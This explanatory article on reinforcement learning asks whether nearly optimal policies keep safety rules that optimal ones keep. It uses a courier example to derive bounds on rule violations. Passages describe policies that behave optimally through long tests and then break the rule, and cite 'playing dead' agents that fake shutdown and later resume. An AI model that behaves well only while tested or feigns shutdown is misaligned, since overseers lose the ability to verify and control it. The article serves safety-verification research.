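# Safety of near-optimal policies: when almost-optimal agents break rules that optimal ones keep

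## What do optimal, near-optimal and safe mean for an agent that maximises reward?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the designer attaches to each thing the agent does. Researchers use the method to train robots, game-playing programs and large language models. Designers often also want the agent to follow specific rules. For example, a delivery robot should never enter a certain area, however much reward it could collect there. Given a good mathematical model of the environment, the designer can test for this before deploying the robot by computing the behaviour that collects the most reward in the model, then proving that this behaviour never breaks the rule.

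The robot may never run the optimal behaviour. Learning algorithms and numerical solvers tend to stop slightly short of it, and behaviour that earns almost as much reward can look quite different. Whether a proof that the optimal behaviour keeps the rule is still useful depends on how one measures "almost as much" and "breaks the rule", and both phrases have more than one sensible reading.

A toy example shows how the readings differ. At each step, a courier either makes a delivery or cuts through a yard. A delivery gives a reward of 1, and the job continues. Cutting through the yard gives a reward of 10 and ends the job, so the courier gets no further reward. The rule is to stay out of the yard.

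### States, policies and values

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" means that what happens next is assumed to depend only on the current state and action.

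A policy π gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. The simplest policies look only at the current state. Others take the whole history into account. The value of a policy from state s is the reward it can expect from there on, with each step of delay multiplying a reward by γ:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

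At γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts for about half as much as the same reward now. If the reward at each step is at most 1, no policy can have a value above 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The courier who delivers forever reaches this maximum, since 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, while the courier who cuts through the yard on the first step earns 10.

V*(s) is the highest value that any policy achieves from s. The action value Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards. Two equations tie them together:

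Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′), summed over next states s′

V*(s) = the largest Q*(s, a) over all actions a.

In a finite MDP with discounting, at least one deterministic, memoryless policy attains V* in every state. In *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point*, Lee (2026) recalls the short proof that a deterministic policy does this if and only if it chooses an action with the largest Q* in every state. If a policy always picks such an action, V* satisfies the equation that determines the policy's value. That equation has only one solution, so the policy's value is V*. Conversely, if a policy attains V* everywhere, substituting V* into its equation shows that each of its actions has the largest Q*. Q* therefore determines the full set of optimal policies, including those that differ only in how they break ties.

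### Two readings of "nearly optimal"

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) call a policy ε-optimal if its value from the start state is at most ε below the best achievable. This is start-state ε-optimality. Chen and colleagues require V^π(s) ≥ V*(s) − ε in every state s, which is statewise ε-optimality. Statewise ε-optimality implies start-state ε-optimality, but not the reverse.

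For exactly optimal policies, the distinction between being optimal from the start and being optimal in later states hardly matters. Jan Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that a policy with the best possible value at the start takes optimal actions after every history it can reach. Any mistake on a reachable path would have lowered the value at the start. This argument fails for ε-optimal policies, because their value at the start can be up to ε below the best possible. Suppose that a state occurs with probability 1 in 1,000, ten steps after the start and never again. A policy that loses 50 units of value there loses less than 0.05 at the start, because the loss is weighted by its probability and discounted. The policy is therefore 0.05-optimal from the start state, even though it is 50 units short of optimal in the rare state.

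A start-state guarantee therefore does little to limit how the agent behaves in unlikely or distant situations. For policies that use memory, the stronger notion has to cover every history, because such a policy can act differently on different visits to the same state. Leike's definition covers every history.

Whether ε is small also depends on the scale of value, so a theorem "for small ε" can mean different things in two papers. For the courier, ε = 1 is one per cent of the best value. Leike's thesis rescales value to lie between 0 and 1, where the same shortfall would be 0.01.

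### Two readings of "breaks the rule"

The rules at issue are invariants, conditions that must hold at every step. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) defines an invariant as the property that every state along a run carries a certain label, such as "outside the yard". Its opposite is a reachability property, which holds if the run ever reaches a state without the label. Checking an invariant therefore means checking whether the agent can reach a forbidden state.

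The violation probability of a policy is the probability that it ever breaks the rule. There is no deadline, so a violation after a million steps counts as much as one on the first step. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) calls a policy safe if this probability stays below a chosen threshold. A strict invariant requires the probability to be zero.

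The fatal mistake can come before the violation. A car heading for a wall too fast to stop has not hit anything yet, but no policy can prevent the crash. Heck and colleagues therefore compute, for each state, the smallest violation probability that any policy can achieve from there. Where that probability is zero, the agent can still keep the invariant with certainty. An action is unsafe if it may lead out of the set of states where the probability is zero. In the courier's case, stepping into the yard is both the mistake and the violation.

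The discounted violation is the expected value of γ^T, where T is the time of the first violation, and a run without any violation contributes zero. It never exceeds the probability of a violation, but it can be far smaller. For example, a policy that always enters the yard for the first time at step 200 has a violation probability of 1 but a discounted violation of about 0.13 at γ = 0.99.

The smaller figure, the discounted violation, is useful because it is the one most directly related to reward. Value is a discounted sum, and the standard theory has a matching discounted count of visits to each state. Chen and colleagues define the discounted occupancy of a state as (1 − γ) times the sum, over all times t, of γ^t times the probability of being in that state at time t. If the agent can never leave the forbidden state, a run that enters it at time T contributes (1 − γ)(γ^T + γ^(T+1) + …)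 = γ^T. The discounted violation is therefore the occupancy of the forbidden state, so results about occupancy apply to it directly, but they do not automatically apply to the violation probability.

### Reward that depends on history

The courier's reward for a delivery is 1 before the first trip through the yard and 0 afterwards, even when the street, the parcel and the action are the same. The reward therefore depends on the past, which an ordinary MDP reward can do only if the state records whether that trip has happened.

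A reward machine keeps a record of the past events that the reward depends on. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite automaton with a set of states U, an initial state, possibly some terminal states, a rule for moving between states, and a rule for giving reward. A labelling function identifies which events have just occurred in the environment, and the machine changes state according to those events. The reward depends on the state the machine is in. In the paper's running example, a robot has to fetch coffee and bring it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in one state, moves to a second when the robot picks up the coffee, and gives a reward of 1 if the robot then reaches the office. Breaking a decoration in either state ends the episode with no reward. Arriving at the office without coffee brings no reward,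 because the machine is still in its first state.

For the courier, two states are enough:

| Machine state | Event | Reward | Next machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| On duty | Delivery | 1 | On duty |
| On duty | Yard | 10 | Off duty |
| Off duty | Either | 0 | Off duty |

The "off duty" state records the violation. The definition in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) includes a dedicated rejecting state of this kind, which marks unrecoverable failure.

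Pairing each environment state s with each machine state u turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP. The pair (s, u) moves to (s′, u′) with the environment's own probability P(s′ | s, a) if the environment's transition takes the machine from u to u′, and with probability zero otherwise. The reward now depends only on the current pair, the action and the next pair. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that every policy earns the same expected discounted reward in this product as in the original problem with the machine attached. The optimal policy on the product needs no memory, but in the original environment the same policy has to remember the machine's state. *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (2023) describes this as memoryless optimal strategies on the product becoming finite-memory strategies on the original MDP.

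Because the construction uses a finite machine, it can tell histories apart only by patterns that a regular expression can describe. It can record whether the agent has ever entered the yard, but it cannot keep an unbounded count of visits to a state.

### The standard check

With these pieces in place, the usual way to check a reward design goes as follows.

1. The designer writes the reward machine, or revises it after an earlier version failed.
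2. A program combines the machine with the environment model into the product MDP.
3. A solver computes Q* on the product and selects an action with the largest Q* in each state. Value iteration, a common method, starts from a guess and repeatedly applies the equation for Q* to it; each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ.
4. Fixing that policy removes all choice from the model and leaves a Markov chain, a process that moves by chance alone. A model checker then computes the probability that the chain ever reaches a forbidden state.

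*Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes the last step using the model checker Storm, which takes such a chain and checks properties such as whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state is below 0.1. An invariant is easier to check. It requires the probability of reaching a forbidden state to be zero, which is true exactly when no sequence of possible transitions leads there from the start. A graph search can determine this without calculating any probabilities.

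The courier needs only one location, so the product has two states, on duty and off duty. From "on duty", a delivery has action value 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, and cutting through the yard has action value 10 + 0.99 × 0 = 10. The optimal policy delivers forever and never reaches "off duty", so its violation probability is zero and the design passes. The unsafe action's value is 90 lower than the delivery's, and this difference is the safety gap Δ of the example. If γ were low enough, the optimal policy would cut through the yard for the reward of 10, and the design would fail.

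### Some optimal policy, or all of them

If two actions tie for the largest Q* in step 3, the solver picks one by some convention, perhaps whichever comes first in its list, and step 4 then examines only the resulting policy. Leike writes in his thesis that the choice between tied actions is "irrelevant and can be arbitrary". That is true for value, but the choice can determine whether the policy is safe.

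Suppose the yard gives a reward of 100 instead of 10. Delivering forever is then worth 100, and so is delivering k times and then cutting through, for every k ≥ 0. All these policies are optimal, but delivering forever has violation probability 0 and the others have violation probability 1. A solver that breaks ties by choosing the first action listed would return the safe policy if "deliver" came first and an unsafe one if "cut through" did.

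"Some optimal policy is safe" and "all optimal policies are safe" are different claims. Kwiatkowska and colleagues make the same distinction between synthesis, which looks for one strategy that satisfies a property, and verification, which checks that every strategy satisfies it. When Alur and colleagues define what it means to translate one objective into another, they use the stronger requirement that every policy optimal for the translation must be optimal for the original. Requiring every optimal policy to be safe seems right too, because the user rarely controls which one a learner will find.

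The stronger claim is not much harder to check. One can delete from the product every action whose Q* is below the largest in its state, and then search what remains for a path from the start to a forbidden state. If there is none, every optimal policy is safe, including those that randomise or use memory. Near-optimal policies can't all be safe unless this holds, because every optimal policy is ε-optimal for every ε. If one optimal policy is unsafe, making ε smaller will not exclude it.

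### Why learners stop short

The solver in step 3 is given the model, whereas a learner usually has only experience. Q-learning, the classic method, keeps an estimate of Q* for each state and action. After every step, it moves that estimate slightly towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate at the next state. As Toro Icarte and colleagues note, Q-learning converges to an optimal policy in the limit if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, but training always ends before then. Large problems also require a neural network in place of the table of estimates, as in deep Q-networks, and this removes even the guarantee in the limit.

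The guarantees available for a finite amount of data are of ε-optimality. One family, called PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct"), bounds the number of rounds in which the learner's current policy fails to be ε-optimal from the start state. The definition, which Alur and colleagues state, doesn't limit when those rounds occur. Chen and colleagues give a result that covers every starting state, for a learner that can sample any action in any state, estimates the model from the samples and then solves it. With S states and A actions, this learner needs on the order of SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, up to logarithmic factors, to be ε-optimal from every state with high probability. Chen and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can achieve this with substantially fewer samples on every MDP. Plain Q-learning needs 1/(1 − γ) times as many samples, and its bound is on the error in the estimated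 action values, so it does not directly bound how far the policy that acts on them is from optimal.

At γ = 0.99, with rewards between 0 and 1, the factor 1/(1 − γ)³ is a million. In the worst case, getting within ε = 1 (one per cent of the largest possible value) of the optimum takes on the order of a million samples for each state and action, ignoring constants and logarithms. Getting within 0.1 takes a hundred times as many. Easy problems need far fewer samples, and a learner would quickly find the better of the courier's two actions. The bound goes to infinity as ε goes to zero, so with finitely many samples a general guarantee of this kind always leaves ε above zero.

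## How much can a policy break an invariant while losing almost no reward?

Every unsafe action loses at least the safety gap Δ in reward, so a policy whose loss ε is much smaller than Δ should rarely take unsafe actions in the near future. This can be turned into an exact bound. Over a long run, however, for every ε above zero there is an ε-optimal courier who enters the yard with probability 1.

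### Where the lost reward goes

The loss from taking action a in state s is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), the value the agent gives up by taking a and acting optimally from then on. This loss is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other. For the courier on duty, the loss is 0 for a delivery and 90 for cutting through the yard.

The performance difference identity says that a policy's total loss is the expected discounted sum of the costs of the actions it takes:

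V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E[ Σ γ^t (V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)) ], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The states and actions on the right are those that occur when the agent follows π. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved a more general form that compares any two policies. They multiply all values by 1 − γ, which rescales both sides equally. *In-Context Compositional Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the special case used here, in which one policy is optimal.

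The proof is a telescoping sum, which *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) sets out in a few lines. By the definition of Q*, the expected cost at step t is

E[ V*(s_t) − r_t − γ V*(s_{t+1}) ].

When we multiply this by γ^t and sum over steps 0 to m, the term γ^{t+1} V*(s_{t+1}) appears with a minus sign at step t and a plus sign at step t + 1, so the intermediate terms cancel. This leaves V*(s₀), minus the discounted reward collected through step m, minus γ^{m+1} times the expected V* of the state after step m. As m grows, the last term shrinks to zero and the discounted reward approaches V^π(s₀).

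The argument also holds if π has memory. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) states the identity for when one of the policies may change over time. This matters because one of the dangerous couriers below counts its steps.

### From lost value to a bound on violations

Suppose the agent starts in a state from which it can keep the invariant with certainty. Safe actions never lead out of the set of such states, so a violation can happen only after an unsafe action. Let τ be the time of the first unsafe action, and count γ^τ as zero if there is none. That action costs at least Δ, and no other term in the identity is negative. So if the policy's loss from the start state is at most ε, then

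ε ≥ Δ · E[γ^τ], and therefore E[γ^τ] ≤ ε/Δ.

The violation cannot come before τ, so the discounted violation is also at most ε/Δ. This bound holds even if the policy randomises and uses memory, and the policy needs to be ε-optimal only from the start state. Computing Δ adds little work to the standard check, because once the solver has computed Q*, a program only has to find the smallest V* − Q* over the unsafe actions.

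With Δ = 90, a courier who loses 1 out of 100 has a discounted violation of at most 1/90, or about 0.011. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) interpret this kind of quantity as an average of failure probabilities over runs of different lengths, with less weight on longer runs. If the job stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, here 1%, the discounted violation is the probability that the courier enters the yard before the job stops. So in a run of random length, averaging 100 steps, the courier breaks the rule with probability at most about 1.1%.

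Wagener and colleagues also prove a bound similar to ε/Δ. In their training problem, a risky action ends the run with a penalty of size R. All other rewards are between 0 and 1, and a penalty-free action is always available, so taking a risky action loses at least R in return. They compare an ε-optimal policy for this problem with a shielded version, in which a backup policy takes over whenever the original policy proposes a risky action. The unshielded policy's discounted violation is at most ε/R higher.

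A designer may prefer a deadline to a random stopping time. If the first unsafe action comes at or before step T, then γ^τ is at least γ^T. The probability of an unsafe action by step T is therefore at most

ε / (Δ γ^T).

For the courier this gives the following limits.

| Loss ε (out of 100) | By step 100 | By step 300 | By step 500 | By step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 23% | no limit | no limit |
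| 0.1 | 0.30% | 2.3% | 17% | no limit |
| 0.01 | 0.030% | 0.23% | 1.7% | no limit |
| 0.001 | 0.0030% | 0.023% | 0.17% | 26% |

"No limit" means that the formula gives a number above 100%. Cutting the loss by a factor of ten extends the guarantee by only about 229 steps, because γ^T shrinks exponentially while ε shrinks only as fast as training improves. As T goes to infinity, the formula grows without bound, so for any positive ε it can't limit the probability that a violation eventually occurs.

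The same factor γ^T appears when researchers constrain safety directly, without considering the loss of reward. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) limits the discounted time that an agent spends in unsafe states. Its theorem explicitly guarantees safety only up to a chosen step T. For 95% safety over 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99, the theorem assumes that some available policy has a lifetime violation probability of at most about 2 in 100 million.

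In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues calculate what a discounted constraint guarantees about the chance of any violation during an episode. If the designer aims for a 1% chance at γ = 0.99, their formula guarantees a chance of at most about 1.7% for an episode of 100 steps and about 30% for 500 steps, but gives no guarantee for 1,000. They train policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone, and a discount below 1 still worked better in their experiments. They also show how to tighten the constraint to compensate for the weaker guarantee. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a cumulative constraint as a more lenient form of a constraint on the whole trajectory, and reports better trade-offs between reward and safety with the stricter one.

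### A small risk at every step

These bounds might be pessimistic, with real near-optimal policies doing much better. Two couriers show that the bounds are exact.

One courier cuts through the yard with probability p = 0.0001 at every step and otherwise delivers. The only costly action is the cut. It happens at step t with probability (1 − p)^t p, so the identity gives a loss of

90p / (1 − γ(1 − p)) = 0.009 / 0.010099 ≈ 0.89.

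This courier earns 99.11 instead of 100. Its discounted violation is 0.0099, which is exactly the loss divided by 90, so no general bound can be better than ε/Δ. Without discounting, the violation is much larger. The probability that the courier has entered the yard is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%, after 1,000 steps and 63% after 10,000, and it tends to 1 as the number of steps grows. If a company runs a thousand such couriers for a thousand steps each, it should expect about 95 of them to enter the yard.

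Better training delays the violation but doesn't make it any less certain to happen eventually. For any ε between 0 and 90, a courier who cuts through with probability p = ε(1 − γ)/(Δ − γε) at each step loses exactly ε. At ε = 0.001, p is about one in nine million. That may be good enough for a robot that runs for only a few thousand steps, but it does not satisfy the invariant.

Policies of this kind are common because learners explore. An epsilon-greedy policy takes a uniformly random action with some small probability p, and otherwise takes the action it considers best. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) bounds the loss of the best such policy by p times the largest loss a mistake could cause, divided by 1 − γ(1 − p), which has the same form as the courier's formula. If the designer leaves exploration switched on after training, the risk of breaking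 the invariant remains even though the reward barely drops.

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) describe the reverse of this problem in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*. They count an agent as safe if every near-optimal policy shuts down within some expected number of steps. They point out that any environment can pass this test if a 1-in-N chance of shutdown is added to every step, since the agent then shuts down after at most N steps on average. Nobody would consider this a solution if N is large. A tiny fixed probability per step makes an event certain eventually, whether or not it is wanted, but an operator still knows very little about when it will happen.

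### Good behaviour, then a violation

The other courier involves no chance at all. It delivers 677 times and then cuts through the yard. There is a single costly action, at t = 677, so the loss is

0.99^677 × 90 ≈ 0.0998.

This courier is within 0.1 of the best possible value and violates the rule with probability 1. It also attains the deadline bound, which for ε = 0.1 reaches 100% between steps 676 and 677. A courier that waits for 1,000 deliveries before breaking the rule loses less than 0.004 in value.

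Testing helps little unless the tests are long. In a 500-step trial, this courier does exactly what the optimal one does, so a tester could not tell them apart by reward or behavior. With enough trials, the tester would at least occasionally catch the courier that takes a small risk at every step.

The delayed courier has to count its deliveries, but a policy can behave the same way without memory. If the first yard lies 677 streets from the depot, a memoryless policy that cuts through every yard it meets will do so. Gunter and colleagues construct a related case, which they call "playing dead", where the agent enters a state that closely resembles shutdown, stays there for a long time and eventually becomes active again.

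### When near-optimality does guarantee safety

A near-optimal policy keeps the invariant forever if it is also deterministic and ε-optimal in every state, with ε smaller than Δ.

For the proof, suppose that such a policy π takes an unsafe action a in a state s from which it could still have kept the invariant. Since π is deterministic, its value in s is the reward for a plus whatever it earns afterwards, and it cannot earn more afterwards than an optimal policy would. Hence

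V^π(s) ≤ Q*(s, a) ≤ V*(s) − Δ < V*(s) − ε.

This contradicts ε-optimality in s, so π takes no unsafe action in any such state. If π starts in one of these states, it never leaves them, and its violation probability is zero.

This result does not involve γ^T, and the required accuracy can be very modest. For the courier, any ε below 90 is enough. The condition is sharp, because the policy that cuts through immediately is ε-optimal at ε = 90.

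The result also means that a finite amount of training can achieve exact safety. If Chen and colleagues' learner outputs a deterministic policy, that policy is safe with high probability once the learner has the number of samples their bound prescribes for an ε just below Δ. The bound requires rewards between 0 and 1, so we divide the courier's rewards by 10, which gives a gap of 9. The bound then prescribes around 12,000 samples for each state and action, ignoring constants and logarithms.

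If the policy has memory, "every state" has to become "every history". The courier that waits for 677 deliveries is deterministic and 0.1-optimal at the start, but after the 677th delivery it is 90 short of the optimum.

### Why randomised policies escape

The proof fails if π can choose actions at random. A policy that takes an unsafe action with probability p in state s loses at least pΔ there, so ε-optimality in s implies only that p ≤ ε/Δ. The courier with the small risk at every step is 0.9-optimal in every state, far below the limit of 90, but still eventually violates the rule.

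One remedy is to remove the randomness after training. Suppose there are A actions in each state and ε is below Δ/A. The unsafe actions in a state then have a combined probability below 1/A, while the most likely action has a probability of at least 1/A. The most likely action is therefore safe, and a policy that always takes it keeps the invariant. It may earn less than the randomised policy, since the most likely action is not necessarily the best one.

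Statewise optimality is somewhat useful even for policies that stay random. The deadline bound then applies from any point in the run, so one can split 1,000 steps into ten blocks of 100 and add up the limits. For the courier who loses 0.89, the chance of breaking the invariant is at most 2.7% in each block, and so at most 27% in total. The true figure is 9.5%, and the start-state bound gives no limit over 1,000 steps. With statewise optimality, the limit grows linearly with the length of the run instead of exponentially.

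A strict invariant may be the wrong requirement for some systems. Gunter and colleagues note that a language model such as GPT assigns some probability to every possible output, and they would not want to call every such model unsafe for that reason. The designer then has to settle for requiring that the invariant hold with a given probability until a given time.

The randomness can also come from the environment. Suppose the courier has a shortcut that gives a reward of 1, like a normal delivery, but one time in 10,000 takes it through the yard and ends the job. The shortcut is an unsafe action because it may lead to a violation. Using it once lowers the expected return by only 0.99 × 0.0001 × 100 = 0.0099, so Δ falls from 90 to 0.0099. A deterministic, memoryless courier who always takes the shortcut loses about 0.98 in expected return and eventually enters the yard with certainty. This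 is consistent with the theorem, which now requires ε below 0.0099. In environments where most actions carry a slight risk, Δ can easily be this small.

The shortcut weakens the bound on the discounted violation less if we divide the reward lost by each unsafe action by the probability that the action leads out of the safe set. The shortcut then loses 0.0099/0.0001 = 99 per expected departure, and the deliberate cut still loses 90. The smaller number, 90, replaces Δ, so the discounted violation is again at most ε/90.

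### When the dangerous state is rare or distant

Unlikely or distant losses barely lower the value at the start state, so a guarantee on that value alone needs a much smaller ε to keep a deterministic policy safe. If the agent first reaches the dangerous state at step t with probability q, an unsafe action there lowers the start state's value by about qγ^tΔ, and ε must be smaller than this amount.

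Suppose the courier spends the first 200 steps on streets without a yard. On one day in 1,000, the dispatcher then sends it to a street that has one. The unsafe action still costs 90 at the moment the courier takes it, but at the start it costs only

0.001 × 0.134 × 90 ≈ 0.012.

A start-state guarantee rules out a courier who always cuts through on that street only when ε is as small as 0.012. A statewise guarantee rules out the same courier at any ε below 90, a threshold over 7,000 times larger.

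Kakade and Langford saw this as a basic flaw in using start-state value as a training objective, because that value is "insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely states". They were concerned with reward, since an agent may need to improve in rarely visited states before it can find a good policy. They proposed restarting the agent from a wider spread of states during training and measuring its average value over those states. This also helps with safety, because if a fraction m of the restarts begin in the dangerous state and the average loss is at most ε, the loss in that state is at most ε/m. With restarts spread evenly over 1,000 states, a deterministic memoryless courier is safe once its average loss is below 90/1,000 = 0.09.

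### Ties and near ties

These results hold only if Δ is positive. In the earlier example of a tie, where the yard gives a reward of 100, Δ is zero, so ε/Δ is undefined and no ε is below Δ. Further training cannot help, so the designer has to change the reward, for example by adding a penalty that widens the gap, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) does.

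Designers choose rewards by hand, often as round numbers, and reuse the same number for several events, which makes exact ties much more likely than if rewards were drawn at random. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that when the reward function is drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability that two different patterns of visited states are both optimal is zero. Even then, near ties can occur, and they are almost as bad. If the yard's reward is uniformly random between 0 and 200, there is a 0.5% probability that the courier's best action is to deliver and Δ is below 1. A policy that loses one per cent of the best value can then cut through immediately.

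The same thesis extends theorems about optimal policies to ε-optimal ones but remarks that ε "may be extremely small", so the extension has little practical interest. Whether the safety results here are more useful depends on Δ, which the designer can compute for a given problem.

A policy can be safe even when Δ is zero. Suppose a second district has deliveries with a reward of 0.5 and a yard with a reward of 60. Delivering there forever is worth 50, so the best action in that district is to cut through the yard. This unsafe action loses no reward, so Δ is zero. But the courier starts in the first district, where deliveries are worth 100, and moving takes one step with no reward. Going to the second district and cutting through is worth 0.99 × 60 = 59.4 at the time of the move, so the courier gives up 40.6 before it reaches the yard there. From the start state, the discounted probability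 of ending up in that yard is therefore at most ε/40.6.

*Near Instance-Optimal PAC Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic MDPs* (2022) distinguishes an action's "value gap" from its "return gap". The value gap is the value lost by taking the action in a given state, while the return gap also reflects the value lost in reaching that state. The value gap is the right measure if the agent might be placed in any state. If the agent always starts from the same state, Δ can make a design look more dangerous than it is.

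### Safe policies that earn little

The bound limits the discounted violation when the loss is small, but a policy with a small violation probability can still have a large loss. If the courier can also wait, which earns a reward of 0, then a courier who waits forever never enters the yard but loses all 100 units of value.

A policy can be safe without earning much reward. Paternain and colleagues warn that large rewards for staying safe can produce policies that are "safe because they do not achieve the goal". Gunter and colleagues discuss an agent that shuts itself down as soon as it can, which is fairly safe but not very useful. Wagener and colleagues deliberately use a backup policy that has to be safe from the start state but does not have to earn much reward.

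The converse fails because, by the identity, the loss adds up the reward lost through all poor actions, and most of these may have nothing to do with the rule. The courier loses 1 by waiting for one step, since everything after it comes one step later. A courier who waits at random on about one step in 112 and delivers on all the others loses 0.89, the same as the courier who cuts through with probability 0.0001 per step. Both earn 99.11 on average. Only the second ever enters the yard, and is certain to do so eventually, but a designer who sees only the average discounted reward cannot tell which of them training has produced.

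## How does the discount factor decide whether the best policy keeps the invariant?

Delivering forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), which rises with γ, while cutting through the yard is worth 10 at any γ. The two values are equal at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the best courier delivers forever, and the safety gap Δ is 90. At γ = 0.89, with the same rewards and the same rule, the best courier cuts through the yard on the first step.

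| γ | Deliver forever | Cut through now | Best policy | Safety gap Δ | Δ as a share of the best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 9.09 | 10 | Cut through | 0 | 0% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 10 | Tie | 0 | 0% |
| 0.901 | 10.10 | 10 | Deliver | 0.10 | 1% |
| 0.91 | 11.11 | 10 | Deliver | 1.11 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 10 | Deliver | 10 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 | Deliver | 90 | 90% |

Below 0.9, the courier cuts through immediately, because delivering once first earns 1 + 10γ, which is less than 10. At exactly 0.9, safety again depends on how the solver breaks ties.

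Just above the switch, the standard check passes by a very small margin. At γ = 0.901, a policy that cuts through at once earns 10, while the optimum is 10.10, so a learner that stops one per cent short of the optimum may have learned to break the rule immediately. The last column of the table equals 10γ − 9, so from γ = 0.9 upwards it rises by ten percentage points for each extra 0.01 of γ.

If the reward for entering the yard is R instead of 10, the switch is at γ = 1 − 1/R, which is why a reward of 100 produced a tie at γ = 0.99. Adding a penalty for entering the yard moves the switch to a lower γ, and keeping the courier out at a lower γ takes a larger penalty.

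### Why the best policy changes only finitely often

The courier example has one switch, and a large MDP may have many, but the number is always finite because of the form a policy's value takes as a function of γ.

Under a deterministic, memoryless policy π, the value of each state is the reward received there plus γ times the expected value of the next state. With n states, this gives n linear equations in n unknowns. Solving them with Cramer's rule gives each value as one determinant divided by another. Both determinants are polynomials in γ, so V^π(s) is a rational function of γ (a ratio of two polynomials).

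The difference between two policies' values is then a rational function too, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at finitely many crossing points. For the courier, the difference between delivering forever and cutting through is (10γ − 9)/(1 − γ), which is zero only at 0.9. A finite MDP has finitely many states and finitely many deterministic, memoryless policies, so it has finitely many crossing points in total. Between two neighbouring crossing points, no pair of policies changes order, so the set of optimal policies stays the same. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) gives this argument as part of a proof that goes back to David Blackwell in 1962.

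A designer who knew all the crossing points could therefore determine safety for every γ with a finite number of checks, one inside each segment and one at each crossing point.

The argument assumes the agent maximises an expected sum of rewards. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, study agents whose objective also depends on how much the total reward varies. With discounting, the best policy for such an agent usually depends on how much time has passed, so comparing a finite list of memoryless policies no longer works.

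### Safe, unsafe, safe again

Making the agent more patient by raising γ does not always fix an unsafe optimum, although the courier example might suggest that it does. A small change to the example gives a case where it fails.

Suppose the yard has a second gate. Going in through it earns nothing on that step, but the courier learns a faster route and from then on earns 1.1 per delivery instead of 1. Using the second gate is worth 1.1γ/(1 − γ), which is more than the 1/(1 − γ) from keeping the rule once γ is above 10/11, or about 0.909. The best policy now keeps the rule only when γ lies between 0.9 and 0.909. Below that range the courier takes the 10 at the first gate, and above it the courier takes the faster route behind the second. Even within the range, the safety gap never exceeds 0.091, because raising γ makes using the first gate a worse choice but using the second a better one.

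Such reversals can happen any number of times. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that, for any even number of discount factors chosen in advance, some MDP has an optimal policy that switches back and forth between the same two policies at exactly those points. In their construction, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while the other starts a fixed sequence of rewards. The second action's value is a polynomial in γ, and suitable rewards make it cross 1 at the chosen discount factors. If the second action breaks the rule, the optimal policy switches between safe and unsafe at each crossing.

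Another of their examples has three actions:

- A pays 1 immediately.
- B pays nothing at first, then 6, then −8, so it is worth 6γ − 8γ².
- C pays nothing at first, then 8/3, then −16/9, so it is worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ².

B is worth more than 1 only when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2. If B is the forbidden action, the design passes the check at γ = 0.2 and at γ = 0.6 but fails at 0.4, so passing at two discount factors does not guarantee passing at those in between.

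C is never worth more than 1, and it reaches 1 only at γ = 3/4. If C is the forbidden action, the best policy is safe just below and just above 3/4, but at exactly 3/4 choosing C is equally good. Near the tie, choosing C loses very little, only 0.00018 at γ = 0.76. A designer who looked only for changes in the best policy would find none around 3/4.

### The Blackwell threshold

If there are finitely many crossing points, the set of optimal policies does not change above the last one. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. The Blackwell threshold is the smallest discount factor above which every discount-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik introduced it as the "Blackwell discount factor". The threshold is 0.9 for the original courier and 10/11 for the courier with two gates.

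The threshold can be higher than the discount factor from which a Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. In the three-action example, A is the only Blackwell-optimal choice and is optimal for every γ from 1/2 upwards, but the threshold is 3/4 because C is also optimal at that point. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that earlier papers often confused the two numbers. The larger one matters for safety, since a solver run at γ = 3/4 could return C.

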